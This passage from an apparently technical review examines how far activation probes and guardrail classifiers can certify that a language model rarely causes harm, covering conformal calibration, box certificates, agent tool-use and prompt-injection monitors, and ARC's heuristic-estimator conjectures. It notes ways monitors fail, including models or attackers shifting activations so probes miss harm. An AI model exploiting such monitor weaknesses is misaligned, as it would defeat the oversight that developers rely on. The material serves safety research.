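The theorem that Ashok and May cite also does not cover the threshold they use. Standard conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the right one in at least a fraction 1 − α of all cases. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) explains for a truthfulness probe that several labels in the set indicate uncertainty, while an empty set, which counts as an error under the theorem, means that the case is too unusual to classify. Ashok and May instead choose the lowest threshold at which 90% of the confident predictions on their validation data are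 right, ignoring the cases where the probe abstains. If only ten cases passed a threshold and the probe got nine right, the rule would accept that threshold, although nine out of ten is consistent with a true accuracy of 61%. Their 90% is therefore better read as a target that the probes usually met.

They also tested probes on multiple-choice and sentiment datasets left out of both training and calibration. Using the probe's prediction in place of the model's written reasoning cut computation by 81% on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3%. On familiar data, across a wider range of tasks, computation fell by 65% with no loss of average accuracy. These figures make the probes look somewhat more reliable than they are, because the probes tended to err on questions the model would have answered wrongly anyway.

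Predictions improved with model size, from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. But the probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't detect a property that depends on knowledge the model lacks. If so, when a model causes harm by mistake, its activations may contain no sign of the harm that a probe could detect.

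### Certifying a region of activations

Conformal prediction limits misses on random new cases. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a monitor catches every case in a region of its internal representation space. They trained three *guardrail classifiers*, models that screen text for harmful content, from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier condenses a prompt into a list of activations, then applies σ to a weighted sum of them, as a linear probe does.

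The team recorded the final activations of 10,000 toxic prompts and drew a box, or *hyper-rectangle*, around them. The lowest score in the box is easy to find. Each activation lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit h. The score is lowest when activations with positive weights are at l and those with negative weights are at h. If the score at that point is above the classifier's threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box, and this certificate is exact. The team rotated the axes to fit the box more tightly without changing the scores, and also tried several smaller boxes around clusters of prompts.

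None of the classifiers could be certified. At both thresholds the team tried, every configuration of boxes contained points that the classifier would pass as harmless. Those points might have been in parts of the boxes with no real prompts, so the team also ran the classifiers on the original prompts, and found toxic ones with scores as low as 0.002 to 0.070. This confirms that the failures are real, but it also means that the single-box result was guaranteed. If a classifier misses even one prompt, a box drawn around all of them must contain a point that it passes as harmless, and running the classifier on the prompts is enough to find that out.

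The second method gives probabilities by fitting a *Gaussian mixture*, one or more bell-shaped clouds, to the same activations. A weighted sum of the activations turns each cloud into a bell curve, and a standard formula gives the share of each curve above the threshold. The table compares these shares with results on 100 toxic and 100 harmless test prompts. The balanced threshold weighs missed toxic prompts against false alarms, and the cautious one is just low enough to catch all 100 toxic prompts.

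| Classifier | Toxic prompts caught, balanced threshold | Share of mixture flagged, balanced | Share of mixture flagged, cautious | Harmless prompts flagged, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86 of 100 | 55% | 100% | 59 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | 85 of 100 | 90% | 98% | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 of 100 | 80% | 80% | 3 of 100 |

These certificates are exact for the fitted mixture, but the mixture may describe the real activations badly. At the balanced threshold, BERT caught 86% of the toxic test prompts, while the rate calculated from the mixture was 55%. At the cautious threshold, the calculated rate rounded to 100%, although Kezins and colleagues had found that BERT scored some toxic prompts in the same data below that threshold. For Llama, they had to fit a mixture that ignores correlations between activations, because one that includes them needs far more data.

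A developer would learn little about actual text from even a perfect certificate for a box. It would guarantee that the classifier flags any text whose activations land in the box, including text that nobody has written yet. But to learn whether a given text lands there, she has to run the classifier, which gives her the verdict anyway. To bound the miss rate, she would need the probability that harmful text lands in the box, and estimating that again requires labelled harmful samples. Llama's single box contained only 23% of held-out toxic prompts, so a certificate for it would not have covered the other 77%.

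A hole is just as hard to interpret, because it is a combination of activations that perhaps no text produces. Kezins and colleagues can't convert it back into a prompt. They also verify only the final calculation, so the certificate doesn't cover the much larger part of the network that turns each text into activations.

### Accuracy without a guarantee

The best argument for reading activations is that they can contain information missing from a model's output. Jiao and Anderson compared pairs of agent trajectories that were identical, except that in one the description of the tool the agent called was missing details needed to use it safely. The text verdicts of three existing guard models ranked the unsafe trajectory as riskier no more often than chance. A single direction in the guards' activations ranked it correctly in up to 94% of pairs, and in general-purpose models in up to 98%.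 The signal almost vanished when the researchers instead damaged the description of a tool that the agent never called.

They then trained probes on six benchmarks and measured *macro-F1*. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are unsafe with the share of unsafe cases that are flagged, and macro-F1 averages this with the matching figure for safe cases. The simple probe on Qwen3-4B averaged 80.7 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the best existing guard, and a version that combined several layers reached 86.2. When they tested on each benchmark after leaving it out of training, the simple probe fell to 62.6 and the multi-layer version to 65.7, while the best guard scored 61.1. On one benchmark, the simple probe dropped from 77.5 to 41.7.

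Jiao and Anderson claim no guarantee, and their data couldn't support a very strong one. The six benchmarks contain 3,996 unsafe trajectories. If a developer held out all of them for calibration and they were exchangeable with future harms, the lowest miss rate she could guarantee would be about one in 4,000. The probe reads the activations of Qwen3-4B, but one of the benchmarks consists of trajectories from five other agents. There, the probe judges a transcript as Qwen3-4B processes it and has no access to the acting agent's internal state.

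### From a reliable probe to a safe model

A probe's low miss rate doesn't show that the model rarely does harm, because a miss rate of 1% is compatible with any harm probability p. To get a limit on p, the developer can run the model on inputs from D and estimate the share f of outputs that the probe flags. Since the probe flags at least a fraction 1 − α of harmful outputs, p is at most f/(1 − α). Because f is estimated from a sample, the 95% confidence limit on p is still slightly above 3/N even if the probe flags nothing in N runs.

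The probe can reduce the rate at which harmful outputs reach users, which is p times the miss rate. Suppose 10,000 clean tests limit p to 3 in 10,000, and 299 harmful calibration cases limit the miss rate to 1%, each with 95% confidence. If the developer blocks everything the probe flags, harmful outputs reach users at most 3 times in a million, with at least 90% confidence. This limit is a hundred times lower than the limit from testing alone, if three premises are true.

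The bound covers only the cases that the labeller calls harmful, so the labels must be right. A probe trained on similar labels may miss the same harmful cases as the labeller. If the labeller misses a tenth of harmful outputs and the probe misses all of those, a 5% miss rate on the rest becomes 14.5% overall. Labels also depend on a definition of harm, and each of Jiao and Anderson's six benchmarks follows its own safety policy.

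Exchangeability is a harder premise to satisfy. If p is 3 in 10,000, collecting 299 harmful outputs from D takes about a million runs, which would have given the developer a much better estimate of p than her 10,000 tests did. For rarer harms, the number of runs needed soon becomes infeasible. In practice she would take her harmful cases from benchmarks, attacks or invented scenarios, and nothing guarantees that those are exchangeable with the failures that will occur in use. Even discarding some of the cases can invalidate the bound, which is why *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) rules out filtering a calibration set by whether the model got each case right.

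Gao's experiments show what can happen when the premise fails. He monitored an agent for signs that it was about to obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. He calibrated the monitor on 100 tasks in which the agent had behaved safely at least once, then tested it on different tasks from the same benchmark. A threshold certified for at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7%. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, a rate that high would have occurred less than once in 500 tries. The threshold certified for 5% produced no false alarms but caught only 2 of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed. On another benchmark, Gao had only 23 safe cases for calibration, too few to certify any threshold.

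The rate of missed harms could shift in the same way. Jiao and Anderson found that openly harmful content and unsafe tool use correspond to nearly perpendicular directions in activation space, so how well a probe detects one is a poor guide to how well it detects the other. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* restored its guarantee under changed data by recalibrating on examples from the new source, though this left more cases for people to review. Recalibrating a miss rate requires harmful examples from the new source. Without them, a bound that still holds when the inputs change requires further assumptions.

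The last premise is that the model doesn't adapt to the probe. A calibration set describes the model that produced it, and further training can change how harmful cases score, especially if that training rewards the model for low probe scores. People can also change activations so that probes miss harm. An attacker who looks for cases the probe misses isn't drawing them at random, so Gao describes his certificates as "marginal, not adversarial". After each update to the model, the developer would need fresh harmful cases from the new version before relying on the old miss rate.

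## Heuristic estimators and the presumption of independence

A developer needs labelled examples of the harm to certify a probe's miss rate, but she can make a heuristic estimate without them, using the weights and the input distribution. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether an algorithm could make such estimates by fixed rules. ARC's later work on neural networks builds on their paper.

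### A habit of mathematicians

Their main example is estimating the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, below some large number N. A random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard to calculate, so mathematicians make a default guess using the *presumption of independence*. Under this rule, if we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we multiply them to estimate the probability of both, and revise the result if we later find a connection. This gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² for each x, and so about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs below N.

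In this case, whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. But x is not a multiple of 3 (unless it is 3 itself), and this raises the chance that x + 2 is a multiple of 3 from a third to a half. Together, all the known corrections increase the estimate by about 30%. The corrected estimate appears to agree with actual counts, though nobody has proved it correct.

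The same first step fails for x and x + 1. Multiplying again gives N/(ln N)² pairs, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance. The method predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, and finding none or two would not be surprising. The second is that someone may discover a connection that overturns the estimate, and the calculated probabilities do not account for this.

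Even an estimated probability of 100% can be wrong. If we presume independence, the equation a³ + b³ = c³ almost surely has solutions in positive whole numbers. A search up to a million finds none, which had about a 5% chance of happening under that presumption. But a complicated formula generates larger solutions from any solution, and every large solution must arise from smaller ones in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 100% to 0%. The method did much better on Euler's 1769 conjecture that three fourth powers never add up to another fourth power. It predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly, and the conjecture was disproved in 1988.

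Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal definition of a valid argument they can't measure how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions. The mathematician Terence Tao had already stated the basic rule in a 2012 blog post. However, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which continues the project, finds few earlier attempts to formalise the rules for such arguments.

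### An algorithm that takes arguments

A *heuristic estimator* is modelled on a proof checker, a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and decides whether the proof is valid. The estimator G takes a quantity Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₘ, and returns a best guess, written G(Y | π₁, …, πₘ). It returns a number even when it receives no arguments. It doesn't search for arguments, so people or other programs have to supply them. Nobody has yet written a satisfactory G for arbitrary quantities.

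Suppose Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. If we haven't calculated any of the square roots, the sensible guess is 4.5 for each of the twenty digits, or 90 in total. An argument might be a calculation showing that the digit for √101 is 5, which should move the estimate to 90.5. A second calculation, showing that the digit for √102 is 4, should move it back to 90.

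The first calculation changes only one of the twenty terms. It doesn't affect the estimate for √102, because nothing in it connects the two digits. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of reasoning *deductive*, and contrast it with the *inductive* reasoning behind sampling, in which we assume that unseen cases resemble those we have seen.

The difference is clear for a function that reads 20 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Without any heuristic arguments, a natural estimate of its average output is 1/2. If someone runs it on 100 random inputs and gets 1 every time, a statistician would conclude that the average is probably above 97%. A deductive estimator would replace 100 of the million or so unknown outputs with 1, leave the rest at 1/2, and return 0.50005. Christiano and colleagues agree that the sample is the more convincing evidence, but they want G to provide the reason for the high average,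 which the sample doesn't. A developer would therefore still have to weigh G's output against her test results when judging p.

### Two gates and a shared input

Christiano and colleagues suggest Boolean circuits as a simple place to study estimators. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that combine bits, and the task is to estimate how often its output is 1 when every input bit is a fair coin flip. The simplest method gives each input bit an average of 1/2 and treats the inputs to every gate as independent. For an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, this means multiplying the two averages.

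For the circuit "x AND x", multiplying the averages gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, but the output is just x, so the true average is 1/2. For "x AND NOT x", the method again gives 1/4, but x can't be both 1 and 0, so the true average is 0. The same estimate is too low for the first circuit and too high for the second.

A single argument corrects both, by pointing out that the gate's two inputs depend on the same bit. The exact rule for a product is

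E[AB] = E[A]E[B] + Cov(A, B),

where the *covariance* Cov(A, B) measures how far A and B tend to rise and fall together. The presumption of independence sets it to zero. A fair bit has a covariance of 1/4 with itself, and NOT reverses the sign. With that term restored, the estimates are 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 for the first circuit and 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 for the second.

The connections are harder to see in larger circuits. Christiano and colleagues work through a circuit with three input bits, in which two AND gates feed a gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Multiplying averages gives each AND gate a 3/8 chance of being 1, and the output a chance of 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, because the AND gates share an input and so agree more often than independent gates would.

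These errors are modest because the probabilities are large. In ARC's example, a detector has three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being met. Presuming independence gives a probability of 10^−18 that all three are met, based on about three million runs. If the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10^−6, a trillion times higher.

A developer would probably catch an overlap this complete. She would need about a million runs to find an input where one condition holds, and could then check the other two. A weaker connection is much harder to find. Suppose one input in a billion contains something that triggers all three conditions. Then p is at least 10^−9, a billion times the estimate, but such inputs account for only 0.1% of the occurrences of each condition, and three million runs have about a 0.3% chance of including one. If none of those runs triggers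 all three conditions, the rule of three limits p to one in a million. Any claim between 10^−6 and 10^−18 depends on what she knows about the network's structure.

An estimator that presumes independence would return 10^−18 whether someone had analysed the network and found the conditions independent or nobody had checked, so readers can't tell from the number alone which is the case.

### Six requirements that no known estimator meets

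Christiano and colleagues narrow down what G should be by listing properties that any reasonable version should have. The symbol Π denotes a set of arguments.

- *Constant expectations*: G(c | Π) = c for any constant c.
- *Linearity*: G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π) for any constants a and b.
- *Respect for proofs*: a proof that X ≥ 0 can be turned into an argument which, once supplied, keeps the estimate of X at or above zero whatever other arguments are added.
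- *Independence of irrelevant arguments*: an argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged.
- *Invariance*: repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- *Presumption of independence*: if Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)·G(Y | Π).

The fourth and sixth are informal, because "irrelevant" and "no reason" have no exact definition here. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that satisfied all six.

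Some of them are easy to satisfy. Suppose G accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the best bounds. Then G never contradicts a proof, but it isn't linear. Take two bits A and B about which nobody can prove anything further. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so they add up to 1. But G returns 1/2 for each product, so its estimates add up to 2.

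Their best candidate, *cumulant propagation*, which carries averages, covariances and higher-order statistics through a calculation, has the opposite problem. It satisfies everything on the list except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and an argument points out that X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, as do Y and Z. Nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, so the method sets it to zero. The estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

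6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative. In fact, if X and Z are both that closely tied to Y, they must be tied to each other, with a covariance of at least 0.62. Treating an unexamined pair as unrelated contradicts what the examined pairs already imply.

Christiano and colleagues reject replacing every impossible negative estimate with zero because this discards the information behind the estimate and breaks linearity, since the separate terms still add up to −1.2. A better default for this example is a covariance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which never makes a square negative. They don't know how to extend that fix to higher-order statistics without an exponential increase in computation.

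The same flaw matters for estimates of p. On Boolean circuits, cumulant propagation can give probability estimates below 0 or above 1, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that this is closely connected to the negative estimates for squares. A developer who gets −0.2 knows that something is wrong, but she couldn't tell from the number alone if an estimate of one in a billion was wrong too.

### Carrying a distribution through a network

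A universal G may be out of reach for a long time, so Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, settles for estimators built for one kind of calculation. A *deduction-projection estimator* alternates between an exact step and a simplifying one. The developer first chooses a family of distributions that are easy to work with. She describes the input by a distribution D₀ from that family and then, for each layer of the network in turn,

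1. works out exactly how the layer's outputs would be distributed if its inputs followed the current description (deduction), and
2. replaces the result with the nearest member of the family, which becomes the description for the next layer (projection).

The estimate is the average of the distribution at the last layer. Without the projections, it would be exact, but the distributions would soon become too complicated to write down. Wu suggests that the heuristic arguments are in effect built into the choice of a family of distributions, because the family determines which relationships each projection preserves.

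The standard example is *covariance propagation*, where the family is the Gaussians, or bell curves in many dimensions. The nearest Gaussian, by a common measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the one with the same means and covariances. In many networks a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix A and adds a vector b. This turns a mean μ into Aμ + b and a covariance matrix Σ into AΣAᵀ, and the result is still exactly Gaussian. The layer then applies a *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An activation with mean μ and standard deviation σ has a new mean of

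μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left. Covariances between two activations after a ReLU have no such formula, so Wu suggests calculating them numerically, one pair at a time.

A single Gaussian activation with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 illustrates the error. After a ReLU its mean is 0.399, which the formula computes exactly. The activation is now zero half the time and positive the other half, but the projection replaces this distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, which puts about 25% of its probability below zero. If the next layer applies another ReLU, the real activation doesn't change, because it is never negative. In the estimate, the second ReLU sets the Gaussian's negative values to zero, which raises the mean to 0.485, about 21% too high. Wu expects covariance propagation to become less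 accurate the further the real activations are from Gaussian.

Wu also gives a case where the method easily beats sampling. A network subtracts 10 from a standard Gaussian input and then applies a ReLU. Its output is above zero with probability around 10^−23, so no feasible number of samples would distinguish it from a network that always outputs zero. But the activation before the ReLU is exactly Gaussian, so the probability can be calculated directly from the Gaussian distribution.

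However, a projection can preserve the average and still ruin the estimate of a rare event. Christiano and colleagues describe 15 balls that start on the left half of a frictionless billiard table, moving in random directions. They estimate the chance that most of the balls are on the left after 20 seconds by treating different balls as independent, which means tracking only the 4 numbers for one ball's position and velocity instead of 60 for the whole table. The answer is almost exactly 50%, which is surely about right. But the calculation has the difference from 50% shrinking exponentially with time, when it actually shrinks much more slowly, roughly as 1/t^15. At long times, most of the difference comes from the small chance that all the balls start out moving almost parallel to the dividing line, far enough apart that they never collide, and so all stay on the left. The estimate leaves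 this out because it treats every pair of balls as having an independent chance of colliding at each moment.

A developer estimating p is in much the same position. She mainly wants the probability of an unusual combination of activations, and unrecorded relationships between the activations can account for nearly all of that probability.

### Errors that an estimator could predict

The six requirements leave a lot undecided, and some estimators that satisfy both linearity and respect for proofs still give unreasonable answers. In 2024, ARC researchers proposed a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They took the idea from probability theory, where a forecaster who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise her forecast should raise it today.

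They first tried to express this through G's estimates of itself. *Iterated estimation* requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever Π′ is part of Π. In the example of the square roots, an estimator that has received only the digit for √101 returns 90.5. If we ask it to estimate what it would return after also receiving the digit for √102, it should again return 90.5. A second condition, *error orthogonality*, requires that no earlier estimate of any quantity X help to predict the error in a later estimate of Y.

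The ARC researchers found two faults in this approach. G could satisfy iterated estimation by detecting questions about its own output and copying the required answer, without making its other estimates any more reasonable. The conditions also give little help in designing G, since even the simplest is about an expression that contains G's own code, and they don't determine what G should return for an ordinary sum or product.

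So the researchers replaced the outer G with a real average. They chose a distribution over expressions Y and called an estimator *accurate* with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − G(Y | Π))·X] = 0.

Accuracy with respect to X requires that the estimator's error be uncorrelated with X, so that adding a multiple of X to the estimate wouldn't improve it. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables, and an estimator returns 3c₂. Its error, 2c₁, averages zero and is uncorrelated with the estimate, but it is correlated with c₁, so the estimator is not accurate with respect to c₁. Adding 2c₁ to the estimate would make it perfect.

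Accuracy seemed promising because it tests whether G has combined several arguments properly. If one argument supplies the predictor X₁ and another supplies X₂, the combined estimate should be accurate with respect to both. *Linear regression*, which finds the weighted sum of the predictors with the smallest average squared error, always achieves this, but the weights are difficult to calculate.

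The researchers tried using regression to combine arguments about the expected product of n correlated Gaussian variables. This expected product is a sum with one term for every way of dividing the variables into pairs, which is too many terms to add up when n is large. Each argument supplies part of the sum. The researchers proved that even when two parts are easy to calculate separately, finding the exact regression weights to combine them can be NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. They conjectured that no efficient way of combining the arguments meets the accuracy conditions. The obvious way to approximate the weights can also require exponentially many samples.

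A second problem suggested that accuracy was the wrong goal even when the weights are available. The *permanent* of a square table of numbers is the sum of all the products that take one entry from each row and each column. One can estimate it from the row totals, the column totals or the overall total. For a 2 × 2 table with a single 1 and three 0s, the permanent is 0, the row and column estimates are both 0, and the overall estimate is 1/8. With weights fitted to tables of random Gaussian entries, regression adds the row and column estimates and subtracts a multiple of the overall estimate, so it returns a negative number for this table even though no entry is negative. A more natural way to combine them is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the overall estimate, which here gives the correct answer, 0. But that estimator isn't accurate, in the technical sense, over any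 natural distribution of tables, so the definition rules it out and favours the regression estimator.

The researchers therefore rejected accuracy as the formal version of their principle and left open what should replace it. By then they had mostly moved on to modelling the distribution of a network's activations directly, as deduction-projection estimators do.

### What an omitted argument can do

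The main objection to using G for safety is still that its estimates don't bound p. An estimate reflects only the arguments that someone has supplied, and the next argument might move it in either direction by any amount.

Reasonable corrections can move a heuristic estimate away from the truth, and they can change it by many orders of magnitude. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the presumption of independence first gives a 2.8% chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%, and allowing for the fact that multiplying a solution by any whole number gives another lowers it to 1.4%. Two further corrections, for how the fourth powers are spread out and for their remainders on division by 5, raise it to 1.7% and then 2.2%. There are no solutions, so the last two corrections make the estimate worse, though each is reasonable, and we could not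 have predicted this from the first two. Wu's estimates of the number of completed Sudoku grids show how large the changes can be. Treating all 27 rules of the puzzle as independent gives 0.00003 grids. A better argument, which accounts exactly for the nine 3 × 3 boxes, gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

An additional argument can make a heuristic estimate less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and we want their sum. The default estimate is 0. If someone proves that A is +1, the estimate should rise to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has made the estimate worse. A sum of a million such terms is typically within a thousand or two of zero, but an advocate who reveals only the positive terms can push the estimate up to about 500,000. In safety work, the advocate could be a developer who looks harder for reasons why her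 model is safe than for reasons why it isn't.

Letting two sides argue doesn't solve this. Suppose each term is +2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so the average is zero. The side arguing for a high total can reveal a +2 on every turn, while its opponent can only answer with a −1. The estimate therefore rises by 1 each round. Christiano and colleagues also construct quantities with proven upper and lower limits for which selected arguments can move the estimate back and forth between those limits forever.

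They reply that G's output is still a reasonable belief if nobody has selected the arguments to mislead, and that, as far as they can tell, the problem affects only badly behaved quantities. For other quantities, they hope to find an estimator that is strongly stable: once it has been given a good argument, its estimate stays close to the value that argument led to, even if an adversary adds other arguments. They admit that if selected arguments could distort estimates of quantities in general as badly, this goal would be impossible and the whole project would be in doubt.

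ARC has since answered more directly that a large remaining error shows the explanation was incomplete. Suppose an argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for a circuit's average output, but sampling shows it is 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. A difference too large to be chance must come from some structure in the circuit, which a better explanation would include. The claim that such an explanation always exists is a separate conjecture.

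This answer is persuasive for quantities that we can sample, but the developer wants an estimator for the values of p that she can't sample. If her estimate is 10^−18 and the truth is 10^−9, she should expect ten million clean test runs either way. She would then have no sign of the error and no reason to look for a better explanation, even though the error may well have a cause that someone could find.

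She might learn more from how her arguments were chosen. Christiano and colleagues point out that if we know someone chose an argument to push an estimate as high as possible, the absence of a stronger one is itself evidence. So a developer could pay a team to find arguments that raise her estimate of p, and take some reassurance if they fail. As with a red-team campaign, the amount of reassurance depends on the team's success rate, which she could measure only on networks with a known hidden connection. G can't make this adjustment, because its inputs don't include how the arguments were chosen.

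## When an explanation should exist: the no-coincidence and matching sampling principles

When random tests contradict a heuristic estimate, ARC argues that the explanation behind the estimate was incomplete, because something in the network must have caused the difference. This assumes that such a cause always exists and that someone could describe it briefly enough for an estimator to use. ARC's researchers have turned this assumption into two conjectures. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is about circuits with an extremely unlikely property. The *matching sampling principle* is about how accurately an estimator can estimate a network's average output in the time that sampling takes.

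### Coincidences and their reasons

Mathematicians already rely on a similar assumption. They are nearly certain that π is *normal*, which means that each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. Nobody is close to a proof, and nobody has even ruled out that every digit beyond some point is a 0 or a 1. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, bases this confidence on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous accident has a reason behind it. A lasting bias in the digits of π would need a reason, and almost every reason he can imagine would have produced a visible bias within the first million digits. Computers have calculated 62.8 trillion digits, with no sign of a pattern.

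The reason for a coincidence may be hard to find. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which is within a trillionth of a whole number. It is this close because it equals 640,320³ + 744 plus some extremely small terms. Deriving this takes advanced number theory, and the closeness looks like an accident to anyone who doesn't know it.

Milder coincidences don't need a reason. Hilton considers possibilities that take 10 bits to specify, of which there are about a thousand. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will, and ARC doesn't claim that those ten happen for a reason. Gowers restricts his principle to sufficiently "natural" statements, which leaves room for judgement. Hilton hopes to rely on the statement's complexity instead of mathematical taste.

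The principle is based on experience, and at least one case is hard to reconcile with it. The Hadamard conjecture is that for every multiple of four, a square table of that size can be filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true. A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 reports that he and his colleagues looked for a simple argument for it and found none. ARC therefore has to hold that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple reason why it is true.

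### A version for circuits

In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Neyman of ARC restates the idea for *reversible circuits*, whose gates never turn two different inputs into the same output. Each circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits. The property P(C) holds if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

P would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit. When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all possible strings, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we should expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is around e^(−1,024), or 10^(−445), and for general n it is about e^(−2^n). But some circuits have P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns all the final zeros into ones.

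The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that reads a circuit C and a string of advice π and either accepts or rejects. V must run in *polynomial* time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input. It must also satisfy two conditions:

- for every C that has property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

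Neyman suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates. Each gate is a randomly chosen reversible function of three bits, and the wires between layers are also random.

V resembles a proof checker, but it can accept false claims. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. We should expect only one distinct hit on average, and the chance of none is 1/e, or about 37%. The circuits of this kind that have property P have it partly by luck, so there is nothing to explain beyond their untouched first n bits. V has to accept them on that basis alone, so it will also accept the other 63%, which lack P. When V accepts an explanation, we therefore learn that P(C) would not be an outrageous coincidence, but P(C) may still be false.

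If 99% became 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, this says that whenever a puzzle with easily checked solutions has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = coNP, and ARC acknowledges that many theorists think even the 99% version of the conjecture is false. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* starts from a slightly weaker version, in which the 99% covers only circuits that lack property P. It proves that this version, with one extra assumption, implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Hilton accepts either version, because almost all random circuits should lack the property. If they didn't, he says, ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

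Neyman suspects that if the conjecture is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by accident. He still thinks researchers could find a particular V that probably works. Some V might satisfy both conditions without using its advice as an explanation, which would make the conjecture true for an uninteresting reason. If the conjecture is false, ARC may stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction.

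Random gates are very different from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for networks with random weights that behave like random functions, giving nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs. They found that this depends on the *activation function*, the function that a layer applies to each of its numbers. Its average output must be zero when its inputs follow a standard bell curve. The S-shaped function tanh meets this condition, and the correlations between the numbers that different inputs produce shrink exponentially with depth. ReLU doesn't meet it, because its average is 0.399. If two inputs produce uncorrelated numbers before a ReLU, the correlation at the next layer is about 0.32, and it approaches 1 as more layers follow. Subtracting 0.399 from every ReLU output fixes this.

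Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the conjecture is about random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, layers of width n, and depth proportional to the logarithm of n. A network has property P if none of the 2^n inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. The conditions on V and π are the same as Neyman's. Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true. They note that their networks have a disadvantage compared with random reversible circuits. The dependence between outputs is exponentially small for the circuits, but they could only show that it is polynomially small for the networks.

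As written, the property seems too common for the conjecture to hold. An output is all negative with probability 2^(−n), and there are 2^n inputs, so we should expect one all-negative output per network. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have none. V would have to accept some π for each of these networks, but the conjecture also requires that 99% of random networks have no acceptable π. One could probably repair this by asking only about the first half of the output numbers, since we should then expect 2^(n/2) inputs to make them all negative, and a network with no such input would be extremely rare.

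### Matching the accuracy of sampling

A developer wants to know the size of p, but a verifier only accepts or rejects. The matching sampling principle is about estimating quantities like p. ARC writes M_θ for a network with weights θ and includes the catastrophe detector in it, so its average output is p. The inputs x are strings of random bits, which a generative model inside the network can turn into realistic text or images. If a developer averages N random runs, her expected squared error is Var[M_θ(x)]/N, where Var[M_θ(x)] is the variance of the network's output. ARC writes N as 1/ε², so a smaller ε means more runs and a more accurate estimate.

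In its first form, the principle says that every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights θ has an explanation π, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. For every ε, the estimator must then satisfy three requirements:

- *Run time*: G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
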